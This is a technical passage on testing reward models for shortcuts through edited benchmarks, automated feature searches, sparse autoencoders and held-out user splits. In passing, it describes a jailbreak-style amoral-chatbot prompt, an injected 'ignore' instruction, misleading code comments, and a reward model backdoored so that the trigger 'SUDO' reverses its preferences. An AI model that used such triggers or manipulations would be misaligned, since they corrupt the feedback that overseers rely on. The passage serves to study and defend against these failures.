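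In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such edits to RewardBench and tested ten of the reward models leading that benchmark as of December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which give each response a score, and three were generative models, which read both responses and name the better one. An edit may change the scores but should not change which response ranks higher. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses may reasonably lower both scores.

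The table gives the smallest and largest drop in accuracy among the ten models, in percentage points. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

| Edit | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | −4 | 2 |
| Chosen response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 | 43 |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet | 7 | 73 |
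| Answer formats of the two maths solutions swapped | −1 | 23 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | −22 | 20 |
| "# bad" after every line of the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 35 | 86 |
| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | 17 | 78 |
| Safety prompt wrapped in a story about an amoral chatbot | −8 | 82 |

The edits with comments show reliance on shortcuts most clearly. When the comments called the correct program bad and the faulty one good, GRM-Llama3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, far below chance, so the model was following the comments. When both programs carried the "bad" comment, its accuracy was still 90%, so the mere presence of comments did not cause the drop. Such a control is useful because it changes the text almost as much but removes the misleading cue.

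Swapping the answer formats reveals a shortcut in the benchmark. In PRM Math, every chosen solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the formats were swapped, Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B model (version 0.2) fell from 95% to 73%. The rough method used earlier to separate content from a shortcut suggests that this model would score about 87% on content alone, so the format was adding about 8 points.

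InternLM2-20B scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it, so it did not rely on the shortcut. The other model did, although the same perfect shortcut was available to both.

The encoded prompts approximate the responses-only baseline because the responses stay readable. With letters shifted two places, six of the seven classifiers still scored between 59% and 66%. Some of that score may come from partly decoding the prompt. The unreadable text can also disrupt the model in other ways, as it must have done for GRM-Llama3-8B, which fell to 19%. The instructions for this edit, as printed in the appendix, mistakenly describe the code as a shift of 13 places, although the worked example uses two.

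A drop can also have causes other than a shortcut. With the amoral-chatbot story in the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter generative reward model fell from 91% to 8%. This kind of reward model is a chat model that reads the prompt as text, so the story may have jailbroken it.

A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a model is stable, because the errors an edit corrects can offset those it causes. QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 83% when the researchers appended meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the text. Its rankings were unstable, but the gain lowers its average drop and makes it look more robust. Developers should also report the share of pairs whose ranking changed in either direction.

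Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to resist rewording. Each training response y had a human rating s and a machine-written paraphrase y′, and the loss penalised any difference between their scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

On the Chat Hard section, the average drop in accuracy under all edits fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, and accuracy on the originals fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On Safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy on the edited pairs fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. A reward model that scored at random would show no drop, so accuracy after the edit should be reported with the drop.

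The more stable reward model also chose better responses in best-of-64 sampling, winning up to 59% of comparisons against the standard one. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases. Part of the advantage might come from the reward model and the judge both scoring Llama's wording higher.

### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark in which one model writes both responses in most pairs, uses a matrix of comparisons instead of single edits. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The reward model scores all six versions, and comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

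Two styles are enough to see how it works. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers about February 1900:

| | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (28 days) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Incorrect (29 days) | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Being correct adds 0.6 to the score and being detailed adds 0.9. Subtracting each incorrect answer's score from each correct answer's gives the matrix:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed |
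|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Correct, detailed | +1.5 | +0.6 |

The reward model scores the correct answer higher in three of the four comparisons. It fails when the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one is detailed, because it rewards detail more than correctness. An ordinary benchmark that paired detailed correct answers with concise wrong ones would include only the bottom-left cell, and the model would score 100%.

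Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy over many prompts. A model with 80% and 78% on the diagonal, 96% at the bottom left and 46% at the top right averages 75%, the same as a model with 75% in every cell. The gap between the two off-diagonal cells measures reliance on style, and it is 50 points for the first model and zero for the second.

The top-right cell should be read alongside the bottom-left one, because a reward model that penalized detail would do very well in the first and badly in the second. Fein and colleagues saw this pattern in the four newer reward models they tested.

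Comparisons across the matrix also depend on the error staying the same when the style changes. A concise version may omit the false step that made an answer wrong, and a detailed one may add a second mistake. The cells then differ in difficulty as well as style.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature first. Automated searches use a language model to suggest features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have GPT-4o read small batches of examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. It writes each pattern, such as "the response has more than 300 words", as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the description.

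The program then runs every pattern on the whole dataset and tests whether it is associated with a label. A pattern has to pass a significance test that corrects for the number of patterns tried, then pass again on a held-out 30% of the data. On an NLI dataset, 625 proposals yielded 172 distinct working patterns, and the method kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

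The researchers ran this search on each domain of RewardBench 2. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a label with and without the feature. For example, 89% of the Safety responses with apologetic language were the chosen ones, which is odds of 8.1 to 1. The odds ratio is 25.5, so the odds without an apology must be 0.32 to 1, or about 24%. The last column below comes from the same calculation:

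| Domain | Feature of the response | Label | Odds ratio | Share with feature | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
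| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |

Most RewardBench 2 prompts have one correct and three incorrect responses, so the baseline rejection rate is 75%. In Focus, 82% of long responses are rejected, only 7 percentage points above that baseline. The 42% rejection rate for shorter responses is more informative, because it means that 58% of them are correct, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

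Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model in this part of the study, so the results describe only the benchmark and do not show that the search recovers known biases of reward models, as they write. For length, the pattern is also the opposite of the familiar bias towards long responses, because the long responses in Focus and Ties tend to be the rejected ones. A reward model with the familiar bias would lose points there, and one that simply favoured short responses would gain them.

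Some of the other features may not be shortcuts. When the right response to a dangerous request is a refusal, an apology is part of the behaviour the benchmark tests. The Math phrase looks more suspicious, because such a specific opening could be the habit of a single response model and would then reveal which model wrote the response. In Ties, the names of Harry Potter's school houses predicted the chosen label, which the researchers attributed to the topic. That feature also passed the held-out check. If it comes from a single prompt, responses to that prompt must have been in both parts of the data, so the check was less independent than it sounds.

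None of the 95 candidates the search tested in the domain for precise instructions was significant. The domain could still contain shortcuts based on tone, topic or vagueness, which a line of Python can't capture.

### From the data to the model

For ordinary text classifiers, UNMASK also tests whether the model uses each feature. It first checks examples that have the feature but not its usual label, where a model that relies on the feature should still predict that label too often. GPT-4o then edits the text to remove the feature while keeping the correct label. UNMASK counts the feature as used if the model's probability for the associated label falls by at least 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

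BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of ten features in the NLI data, and its successor RoBERTa used six. In film reviews, words such as "awful" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 features tested in the reviews counted as used.

The paper gives one negative result too much weight. The feature with the highest odds ratio in the NLI data (10.01) failed the test for both models, and the researchers take this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee that a model uses a feature. But removing the feature lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two features that passed with BERT. The test had only 27 distinct examples, compared with 75 and 78 for those two, so it does not establish whether the models used the feature.

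Other searches start from the reward model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, has a language model propose a bias in plain words, test whether the reward model favours responses that show it, and refine the most promising ideas over several rounds. The search found that Skywork-V2-8B favours redundant spacing and hallucinated content, including unsupported quotations. The researchers also planted artificial biases to estimate how many the search would find. Natural biases may be subtler, though, and this check doesn't measure how many of the reported biases are false alarms.

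*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for individual rankings and keeps those that hold up when tested on altered responses. From 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, it identified six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks, which suggests that the candidates were real. But a sample of 50 pairs can miss rare biases. A bias that affects 1% of pairs has a 39% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 92% for one that affects 5%.

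### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shortcuts in a reward model's internal state instead of in the text it scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained them on four reward models and looked for internal features that become active when a harmless-looking edit reverses a ranking.

The researchers started with pairs of responses that the reward model ranked correctly and reversed the ranking in one of three ways. In the first, they found the words with the most influence on the score and had GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating this until the preference flipped. In the second, they added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. In the third, they used a reward model that had been poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed its preferences.

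A small classifier was used to tell original pairs from flipped ones. Its input was the absolute difference between the two responses in each autoencoder feature, after averaging the feature over the words of each response. On paraphrased pairs from a harmlessness dataset, with Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B V2 model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time. With the model's raw internal state in place of the autoencoder's features, it was right 50.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because the autoencoder sets weak signals to zero at each word before the averaging, so a strong signal at a few words is less likely to disappear.

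The classifier may have learned to detect GPT-4o's style rather than instability, since every flipped paraphrase contains GPT-4o's wording and no original pair does. Testing it on paraphrased pairs whose ranking did not flip would distinguish the two explanations. This objection applies less to the poisoned model, where the responses stay the same and the classifier still reached 92.7%, but there it may have detected the trigger word rather than the reversal.

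Intervening on the features gives stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features linked to the trigger, the poisoned model again ranked 95.1% of the flipped harmlessness pairs correctly and kept 95.6% of its correct rankings on the originals. The shortcut in this test was known in advance, and the method found it. For paraphrases with the Skywork model, suppression restored only 29.5% of the rankings and made 14.2% of the correct ones wrong.

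So the method works best on a concentrated cue. Fein and colleagues likewise distinguish reward model failures that a linear edit of the internal state can correct from those it cannot. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar encoder to find which attributes affect a reward model's scores, such as length or confidence, and then adjusts only the final layer, which computes the score. It selects the corrections separately for each dataset. One version improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points across five reward models.

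### Regression on annotated features

Regression can estimate the influence of many features at once without editing any text. *SEAL* (2025) regresses reward scores on features labelled in the responses. It separates the features that training was supposed to instil (target features) from those it was not (spoiler features). Verhoeven and colleagues did the same kind of analysis with memorisation scores in place of rewards.

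For preference pairs, the regression can use differences between the two responses:

score gap = b₁ · (difference in length) + b₂ · (difference in list use) + … + error

Each coefficient estimates how much a feature changes the score when the other listed features stay the same. A large coefficient for a feature that should not matter signals a shortcut.

Fitting the same features to the human choices shows whether the reward model favors a feature more than people do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response, so a logistic regression on the choices yields coefficients on the same scale. Suppose the coefficient for including a list is 0.3 for people and 1.1 for the reward model. The difference of 0.8 means the reward model overstates the odds that people prefer a response with a list by a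 factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. Long training can widen all the gaps between a reward model's scores, so developers should rescale the scores to match the human choices as closely as possible before comparing coefficients.

The main danger is an unlabelled feature, such as correctness, which Verhoeven and colleagues also did not annotate. Suppose the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is exactly twice their difference in quality, and length has no effect. If 100 extra words usually come with 0.3 more quality, a regression that includes length but omits quality will give length a coefficient of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points per 100 words, and the model will wrongly appear to rely on length.

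If a language model often mislabels a feature, the feature's regression coefficient usually shrinks towards zero, so a real shortcut can look harmless. When features nearly always occur together, as headings and bullet points do, the regression divides their combined effect between them unpredictably. Regression is therefore more useful for choosing which features to edit than for proving that the reward model uses them.

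### Edits that change too much

An edit proves that a reward model relies on a feature only if it changes nothing else, and few edits meet that condition. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, one paraphrase turns a gentle remark that someone seems to use alcohol to calm down into "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice is the same, but the tone is flippant, and a reader might well change their preference. The procedure also keeps rewriting until the ranking flips, which favours rewrites that have drifted from the original. It can show that rewordings that flip the ranking exist, but not how common they are.

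Rewriting also adds the rewriter's own style. When Llama-3-70B paraphrases both responses, as in reWordBench, it weakens the features that identified the original authors. A fall in accuracy could mean that the reward model had relied on those features, or that the paraphrase blurred the difference in quality. Repeating the test with a second, unrelated rewriter would help, because reliance on the original authorship should lower accuracy with both.

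A human audit can reduce uncertainty about how often edits change the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer check 100 edits that their automatic judge had accepted. The original label was still correct in 94, and the edit had removed the feature in 98. If 6% of edits reverse the right answer, even a perfect reward model appears to lose 6 points. With only 100 edits checked, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so label errors alone could explain a 5-point drop after machine rewriting, but not a 40-point drop.

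Edits made by a fixed rule avoid the rewriter's style, but they can produce text unlike any in the reward model's training data. As with the code comments, the remedy is a matched edit that is just as strange but favours neither response.

### An order by cost

The tests differ greatly in cost, and the cheap ones help to choose what the expensive ones should examine:

| Step | Test | New work required |
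|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length and response-model baselines for each subset | counting words and wins |
| 2 | Accuracy where the feature favours the chosen response, and where it does not | none, if scores exist |
| 3 | Blanked or exchanged prompts, and edits by fixed rules | scoring the pairs again |
| 4 | Automated search for patterns in the data | a few dollars of language model use |
| 5 | Regression on annotated features | labels for every response |
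| 6 | Machine rewrites and the style matrix | rewriting, rescoring and a human audit |
| 7 | A responses-only reward model, or a sparse autoencoder | training a new network |

UNMASK's search of 5,000 NLI examples cost about $2.40, and making and checking the edits cost another $7.10. Repeating the search with an openly available model took about half an hour and cost about $3. Researchers can take a pattern found in step 4 straight back to step 2, because the existing scores are enough to show whether accuracy depends on it.

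Developers can stop early if a feature hardly predicts the label and accuracy is the same whether or not the feature agrees with the label. If accuracy differs and a fixed rule can change the feature, step 3 may be enough to show whether the reward model relies on it. No simple rule can change tone, vagueness or jargon, so developers need step 6 before they can claim that a reward model relies on them, and money for human checking is best spent on that step.

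## Holding out users and groups of users

A developer can build a test set in which a suspected shortcut should stop working, instead of editing the pairs in an existing benchmark. For example, if a reward model has learned the habits of particular users, it should predict the choices of new users less accurately than those of users it trained on. How much this test reveals depends on how similar the two groups of users are.

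### Three levels of separation

A new-pairs test uses new preference pairs from users who also supplied training pairs. A new-users test uses pairs from people who supplied no training pairs, although others from the same groups did. A new-groups test uses pairs from a group, such as a country, a level of education or a recruitment wave, whose members supplied no training pairs.

| Test | Shortcuts it removes | Shortcuts it leaves |
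|---|---|---|
| New pairs, known users | memory of the exact pair, and of single responses if all pairs from a turn stay together | habits of individual users, group traits, anything common to the dataset |
| New users, known groups | habits of individual users as well | group traits, anything common to the dataset |
| New groups | traits of the held-out group as well | anything common to the dataset, such as response models, length or formatting |

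A prompt can contain clues about who wrote it. Suppose one user asks mostly about her horses and nearly always picks the shortest response. The reward model can learn that questions about horses call for short answers. This raises its score when it is tested on new pairs from her, but does little to help it predict the choices of a new user with other interests.

Suppose most Brazilian users in the data like a warm tone. The reward model can learn to favour warmth whenever a prompt mentions a Brazilian city, and this will also help it predict the preferences of new Brazilian users. It can't learn this link if the training data includes no Brazilians, so only a test that holds out whole groups shows how well the model does without the link.

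None of these tests removes a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. *LoRe* (2025) adapts reward models to individual users and splits PRISM into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses appeared in brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could reach about 98% accuracy by choosing the response without brackets, and accuracy fell to about 59% once the bug was fixed. Every user's pairs had the brackets, so a user split could not have exposed the problem. Eldagla and colleagues write that the bug affected the accuracies in the LoRe paper, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team.

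### A user-level split, step by step

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results, and check that each has enough people. A breakdown of PRISM's 1,500 participants by Verhoeven and colleagues implies about 88 in Africa but only 18 in East Asia.
2. Assign users to training, validation or test before making any pairs. Everything a user wrote or rated then goes to the same side. This also keeps together the pairs that share a response, which a random split of pairs does not.
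3. Remove from the training data any prompt that also appears in the test set, along with near copies. Several users received the same pre-written prompts in Community Alignment, so separating the users does not separate all the prompts.
4. Train on the remaining groups, and use validation users from those groups to decide when to stop. Choosing the stopping point on the held-out group would fit the reward model to it.
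5. Repeat the training with each group held out in turn. For comparison, also hold out individual users while the rest of their group stays in training. Keep the number of training pairs the same in both cases by deleting surplus pairs at random.
6. Report the accuracy for each group, the average over groups and the worst group.

The following invented dataset has six users from three countries and 200 pairs. The last two columns give the number of correct rankings for each user, first with the user's compatriot in training and then with the whole country held out:

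| User | Country | Test pairs | Correct, compatriot in training | Correct, country held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brazil | 40 | 26 (65%) | 25 (63%) |
| Bruno | Brazil | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Chloé | France | 30 | 21 (70%) | 19 (63%) |
| Denis | France | 30 | 20 (67%) | 20 (67%) |
| Esha | India | 60 | 42 (70%) | 27 (45%) |
| Farid | India | 20 | 12 (60%) | 13 (65%) |

Suppose Ana and Esha both answered the same pre-written prompt, and each has three pairs from it. If the developer holds out Brazil, the other four users have 140 pairs, and removing Esha's three leaves 137 for training. If the developer holds out only Ana, 157 pairs would remain for training, so the developer deletes 20 at random to make the comparison fair.

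When the training data includes other users from the same countries, the reward model ranks 135 of the 200 pairs correctly, or 67.5%. When whole countries are held out, it scores 65% on Brazil, 65% on France and 50% on India. The average over countries is 60%, but a developer who published only that figure would hide most of the problem, which is that the model does no better than chance on India.

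The drop in India's score comes entirely from Esha, who supplied three quarters of the country's pairs, while Farid's score rose slightly. If each person gets equal weight, India scores 55%. Without data from more Indian users, we can't tell whether the reward model does worse on Indian users in general or only on Esha.

Real groups also overlap. In the English-language part of Community Alignment, 56% of users live in India and 44% in the United States. Everyone listed as Dravidian or Indo-Aryan lives in India, so holding out the Dravidian users would leave many other users from India in training. Holding out the second recruitment wave removes nearly all of the less-educated users, so a drop in performance could come from either the recruitment wave or education.

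### Early work on annotators and reviewers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training language models on human comparisons, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same workers who labelled its training data. Good results would show that the model had fitted those workers' judgements, which may include quirks of the labelling process.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured the problem on three language datasets written by crowdworkers. A few people often wrote most of the examples. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 questions based on scientific facts. BERT could often identify the writer of an example from its text. Adding the writer's identity to the input raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

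They then held out five writers at a time and compared the results with those from random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five sets of writers they tried. On CommonsenseQA, another question set, accuracy ranged from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. On MNLI, a much larger dataset of sentence pairs, it ranged from 5 points lower to 3 points higher.

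A drop in accuracy could also mean that the held-out writers had produced harder examples. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. If the examples were just hard, training on some of them should make little difference. Accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI. The low scores on the two question sets therefore came mainly from unfamiliar writers, while the low scores on MNLI came mostly from the difficulty of the examples.

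Preference data would probably show smaller drops, because users who judge chat responses write only the prompt, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators wrote the text that contained the answer. The closest counterpart here to a crowdworker's writing habits is the style of a response model.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, applied the same idea to Amazon reviews. The model predicts a review's star rating from its text. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has about 100,000 reviews by 1,334 others. Besides average accuracy, WILDS reports accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model is more accurate for about 90% of reviewers. This measure is steadier than accuracy for the worst reviewer, which may be low by chance. According to WILDS, the main problem is that accuracy varies between reviewers,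 and it drops further for reviewers absent from training.

Reviewers also differ in how they turn opinions into stars. Two people may both write "works fine," but one gives five stars and the other three. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that a model did better, both on average and at the 10th percentile, when it also received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Much of this difference cancels out in preference pairs, because a generous user rates both responses higher, but differences in taste, such as a liking for short answers, remain.

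### Held-out raters in preference data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes an early test of reward models on new users. The researchers divided their labelers into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training set and 69.6% for the held-out group, which shows that the reward models had not merely fitted individual labelers. But all five groups came from the same pool of hired labelers, so the result leaves open how the models would do on people recruited in another way.

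*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals that papers on personalised reward models often mix up. Intra-user generalisation means predicting new choices by people in the training data, and inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population. The paper points out that variational preference learning, an earlier method, had been tested by its developers only for intra-user generalisation.

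They also derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on a sample can lie from its average loss on the whole population. For m users with n pairs each, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

difference ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss within a user's pairs, and B is the variance between users' average losses. Both refer to a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Collecting more pairs per user shrinks only W/n, so B sets a floor that only more users can lower. With invented values of W = 0.05 and B = 0.01, and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

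| Users | Pairs per user | Total pairs | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.007 |

Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same 100 people brings almost no improvement. Barreto and colleagues apply this result to collecting training data, but this version of the formula holds for any model chosen in advance, so it also applies to a test set. A test on new users should therefore include many people, even if each supplies only a few pairs. The formula assumes that the users are a random sample of the population, so its guarantee does not cover a country or recruitment wave that the sample left out.

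Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model learns a set of features common to all raters and gives each person a separate weight for each feature. To adapt to someone new, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. They first tested it on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. After training the model on labels from one set of these users, they tested it on 500 others. With ten labelled pairs from each new user, it predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

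The 500 users were new, but they came from the same random process as the training raters, which makes the test easy when tastes are similar. If users have a 90% chance of liking each of the 13 properties, about a quarter of them like all 13, and the training raters almost certainly include someone with exactly that taste.

For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users, with eight ranking the responses in one dataset and ten ranking those in another. In each round, one of them served as the new user and provided 50 labelled pairs for adaptation, while the others provided the training labels. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or beat two baselines, one that does not adapt to the user and one that adapts only its final layer.

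Because the reward models agreed so often, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. On such pairs, a model that gives everyone the same ranking can agree with at most five of the eight simulated users (62.5%), or seven of the ten (70%). The filter therefore favours, by design, models that adapt to individual users. A reward model is also a poor substitute for a person, because it reflects the average choices of many people and may share training data and shortcuts with the other simulated users. If two of the eight are closely related, holding out one leaves a very similar one in the training set.

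Eldagla and colleagues tested generalization to new users with real people from the Community Alignment dataset. They learned weights for a Skywork reward model's internal representation of each response, with one set shared by everyone plus a small deviation for each user. They fitted the shared weights on 140 users and tested them on 60 others from the same population. On these new users, the shared weights beat the original Skywork model by 2.9 points, almost as much as the 3.0-point gain in a separate experiment on new pairs from known users.

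None of these studies holds out a country, an education level or a recruitment wave from training. They therefore support the narrow claim that reward models generalize well to new people recruited in the same way as the people in the training data.

### Benchmarks that vary preferences

Two benchmarks from 2026 also deal with differences between people, though neither measures what happens when users are new.

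*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 items, each with four responses to the same task in different styles. Seven language models wrote the responses at specified levels of formality, detail, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which it is the best of the four. One item is about the meaning of "armed robbery". Its terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and its casual, wordy response with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which gives 13,164 prompts in all.

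Each of the four responses is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that ignores the prompt scores exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-4, unless it gives tied scores. The best results among 24 reward models were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best-of-4. This design guards well against shortcuts that rely only on the responses. But the prompt describes the preference, so the benchmark measures whether a reward model can follow stated preferences, and it includes no users whose tastes the model has to predict.

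*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 real questions, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covers the list and another that avoids it. By default, the reward model receives neither the list nor the asker's history. The highest score was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash itself reached in one of three subject areas.

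A reward model given no information about the user can score above 50% only if the chosen responses also have a general advantage. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between personal wishes and what most people like, and report checks that rule out stylistic shortcuts. They also write that the two responses differ only in how well they fit the person, but their human ratings show a gap in general quality. In the society and culture section, the chosen responses averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

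Each user has only one question, so any split by question also separates the users. But the benchmark has no matching test on known users, so it can't measure how much accuracy drops for new users. Ma and colleagues report that its scores predict the quality of a policy's responses better than earlier personalised benchmarks do, so it may be useful for other purposes.

| Study | Whose preferences | Holds out users? |
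|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, first test | simulated users with 13 likes or dislikes | yes, 500 from the same simulated population |
| Barreto and colleagues, second test | 8 or 10 reward models | yes, one at a time, but they are not people |
| Eldagla and colleagues | real Community Alignment users | yes, 60 |
| Zhou and Li | wishes that language models wrote into the prompts | no, it varies the preferences |
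| Ma and colleagues | one real user per question | only incidentally, with no comparison to known users |

### When a new group holds different values

A reward model's accuracy may drop on a new group because the group has different preferences, so a drop does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Suppose that 70% of people in the known groups prefer response A in every test pair, while in the new group 70% prefer A in half of the pairs and 40% in the other half. A reward model that has learned the known groups' preferences perfectly always ranks A higher. It scores 70% on new users from the known groups and 55% on the new group, a drop of 15 points without any shortcut. Even a reward model trained on the new group could score at most 65% on it.

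A reward model that relies on a shortcut, such as always favouring the longer response, could produce the same numbers. If people chose the longer response in 70% of pairs in the known groups and 55% in the new group, the model's accuracy would again be 70% and 55%. The new group might judge the same kinds of responses differently, or it might ask questions for which length is a worse guide to quality.

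Having both groups judge identical pairs is the most direct way to separate differences in values from differences in the conversations. Because the text is the same, a consistent difference in choices must come from the people or the conditions under which they judged. If the groups choose alike on the shared pairs but the reward model still does worse on the new group's own conversations, a difference in values is a less likely explanation. Community Alignment's pre-written prompts provide a small number of such pairs. These need to stay out of training, so a developer can set them aside when removing shared prompts. Groups recruited in different waves may still differ in experience or effort as well as in values.

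Real disagreement between users can still be a problem for the developer. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. However well the reward model has learned, a single score for each response cannot match the preferences of nearly half of them. Removing shortcuts will not help with this, so the developer has to adapt the model to the user or decide whose preferences it should serve.

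### What a few labels from each new user can settle

When shared pairs are not available, a few labelled examples from each new user can narrow down the explanations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) divides each user's pairs into a reference set, from which the model infers the person's preferences, and a separate target set for scoring. All pairs from the same conversation should go in the same set, since they share most of their text.

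Eldagla and colleagues add a useful control. They score a user's pairs in three ways: with weights fitted to that user, with weights fitted to a different, randomly chosen user, and with weights fitted to everyone. If the user's own labels help but another user's don't, the gain must come from something specific to that person. Choosing the other user from the same group, and then from a different one, extends the comparison to groups:

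| Result on the target pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No labels help | noisy choices, hard pairs, or preferences the frozen features cannot represent |
| Only the user's own labels help | individual taste |
| Labels from anyone in the new group help, and labels from other groups do not | a difference common to the group, either in values or in how well a shortcut works |

The developer cannot tell from labels alone which of the two possibilities in the last row is true. If a reward model favours long responses and the new users tend to choose short ones, adaptation will lower the weight on length in either case. To distinguish the two possibilities, the developer needs the shared pairs, or edited pairs in which only length changes.

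On real data, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from adaptation. With five labelled pairs per new user, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared weights alone, because the model fitted noise. With 50 pairs, it did no better than the shared weights. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, weights fitted to a user predicted that user's preferences no better than another user's weights did.

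The researchers checked that their method could find personal preferences when they existed. For simulated users with conflicting tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points on average. When the researchers planted two opposing tastes in PRISM's data, personal weights reached 88% and shared weights 57%. But in both checks, they defined the tastes in terms of the Skywork model's internal representation, which was therefore bound to contain them. Real tastes may depend on features it does not capture. Barreto and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they adapted only the final layer of a reward model trained without distinguishing users, which did not improve it. The null result on real data is therefore weak evidence that users agree.

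Adaptation also changes what the test measures. Once a reward model has trained on a user's labels, that user is no longer new, and the score measures how quickly the model learns about people. Most reward models in use receive no labels from the person they serve, so developers should report accuracy first with no labels and then with several label counts, such as the 5, 10, 25 and 50 pairs that Eldagla and colleagues used.

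The labels used for adaptation can also introduce new shortcuts. In PRISM, a few of a user's choices may reveal which response model that person tends to like, and the same response models appear in the target pairs. Adaptation also leaves less data for testing. An average PRISM user supplied about 41 pairs, so using 30 for adaptation leaves about 11.

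## Holding out the models that wrote the responses

Even when PRISM is split by user, the new users rate responses from the same 21 response models, so a reward model that has learned which of these usually win can use that to predict the new users' preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found signs of this on PRISM. To measure how well a reward model does without this shortcut, a developer has to keep some response models out of training.

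### How recognisable response models are

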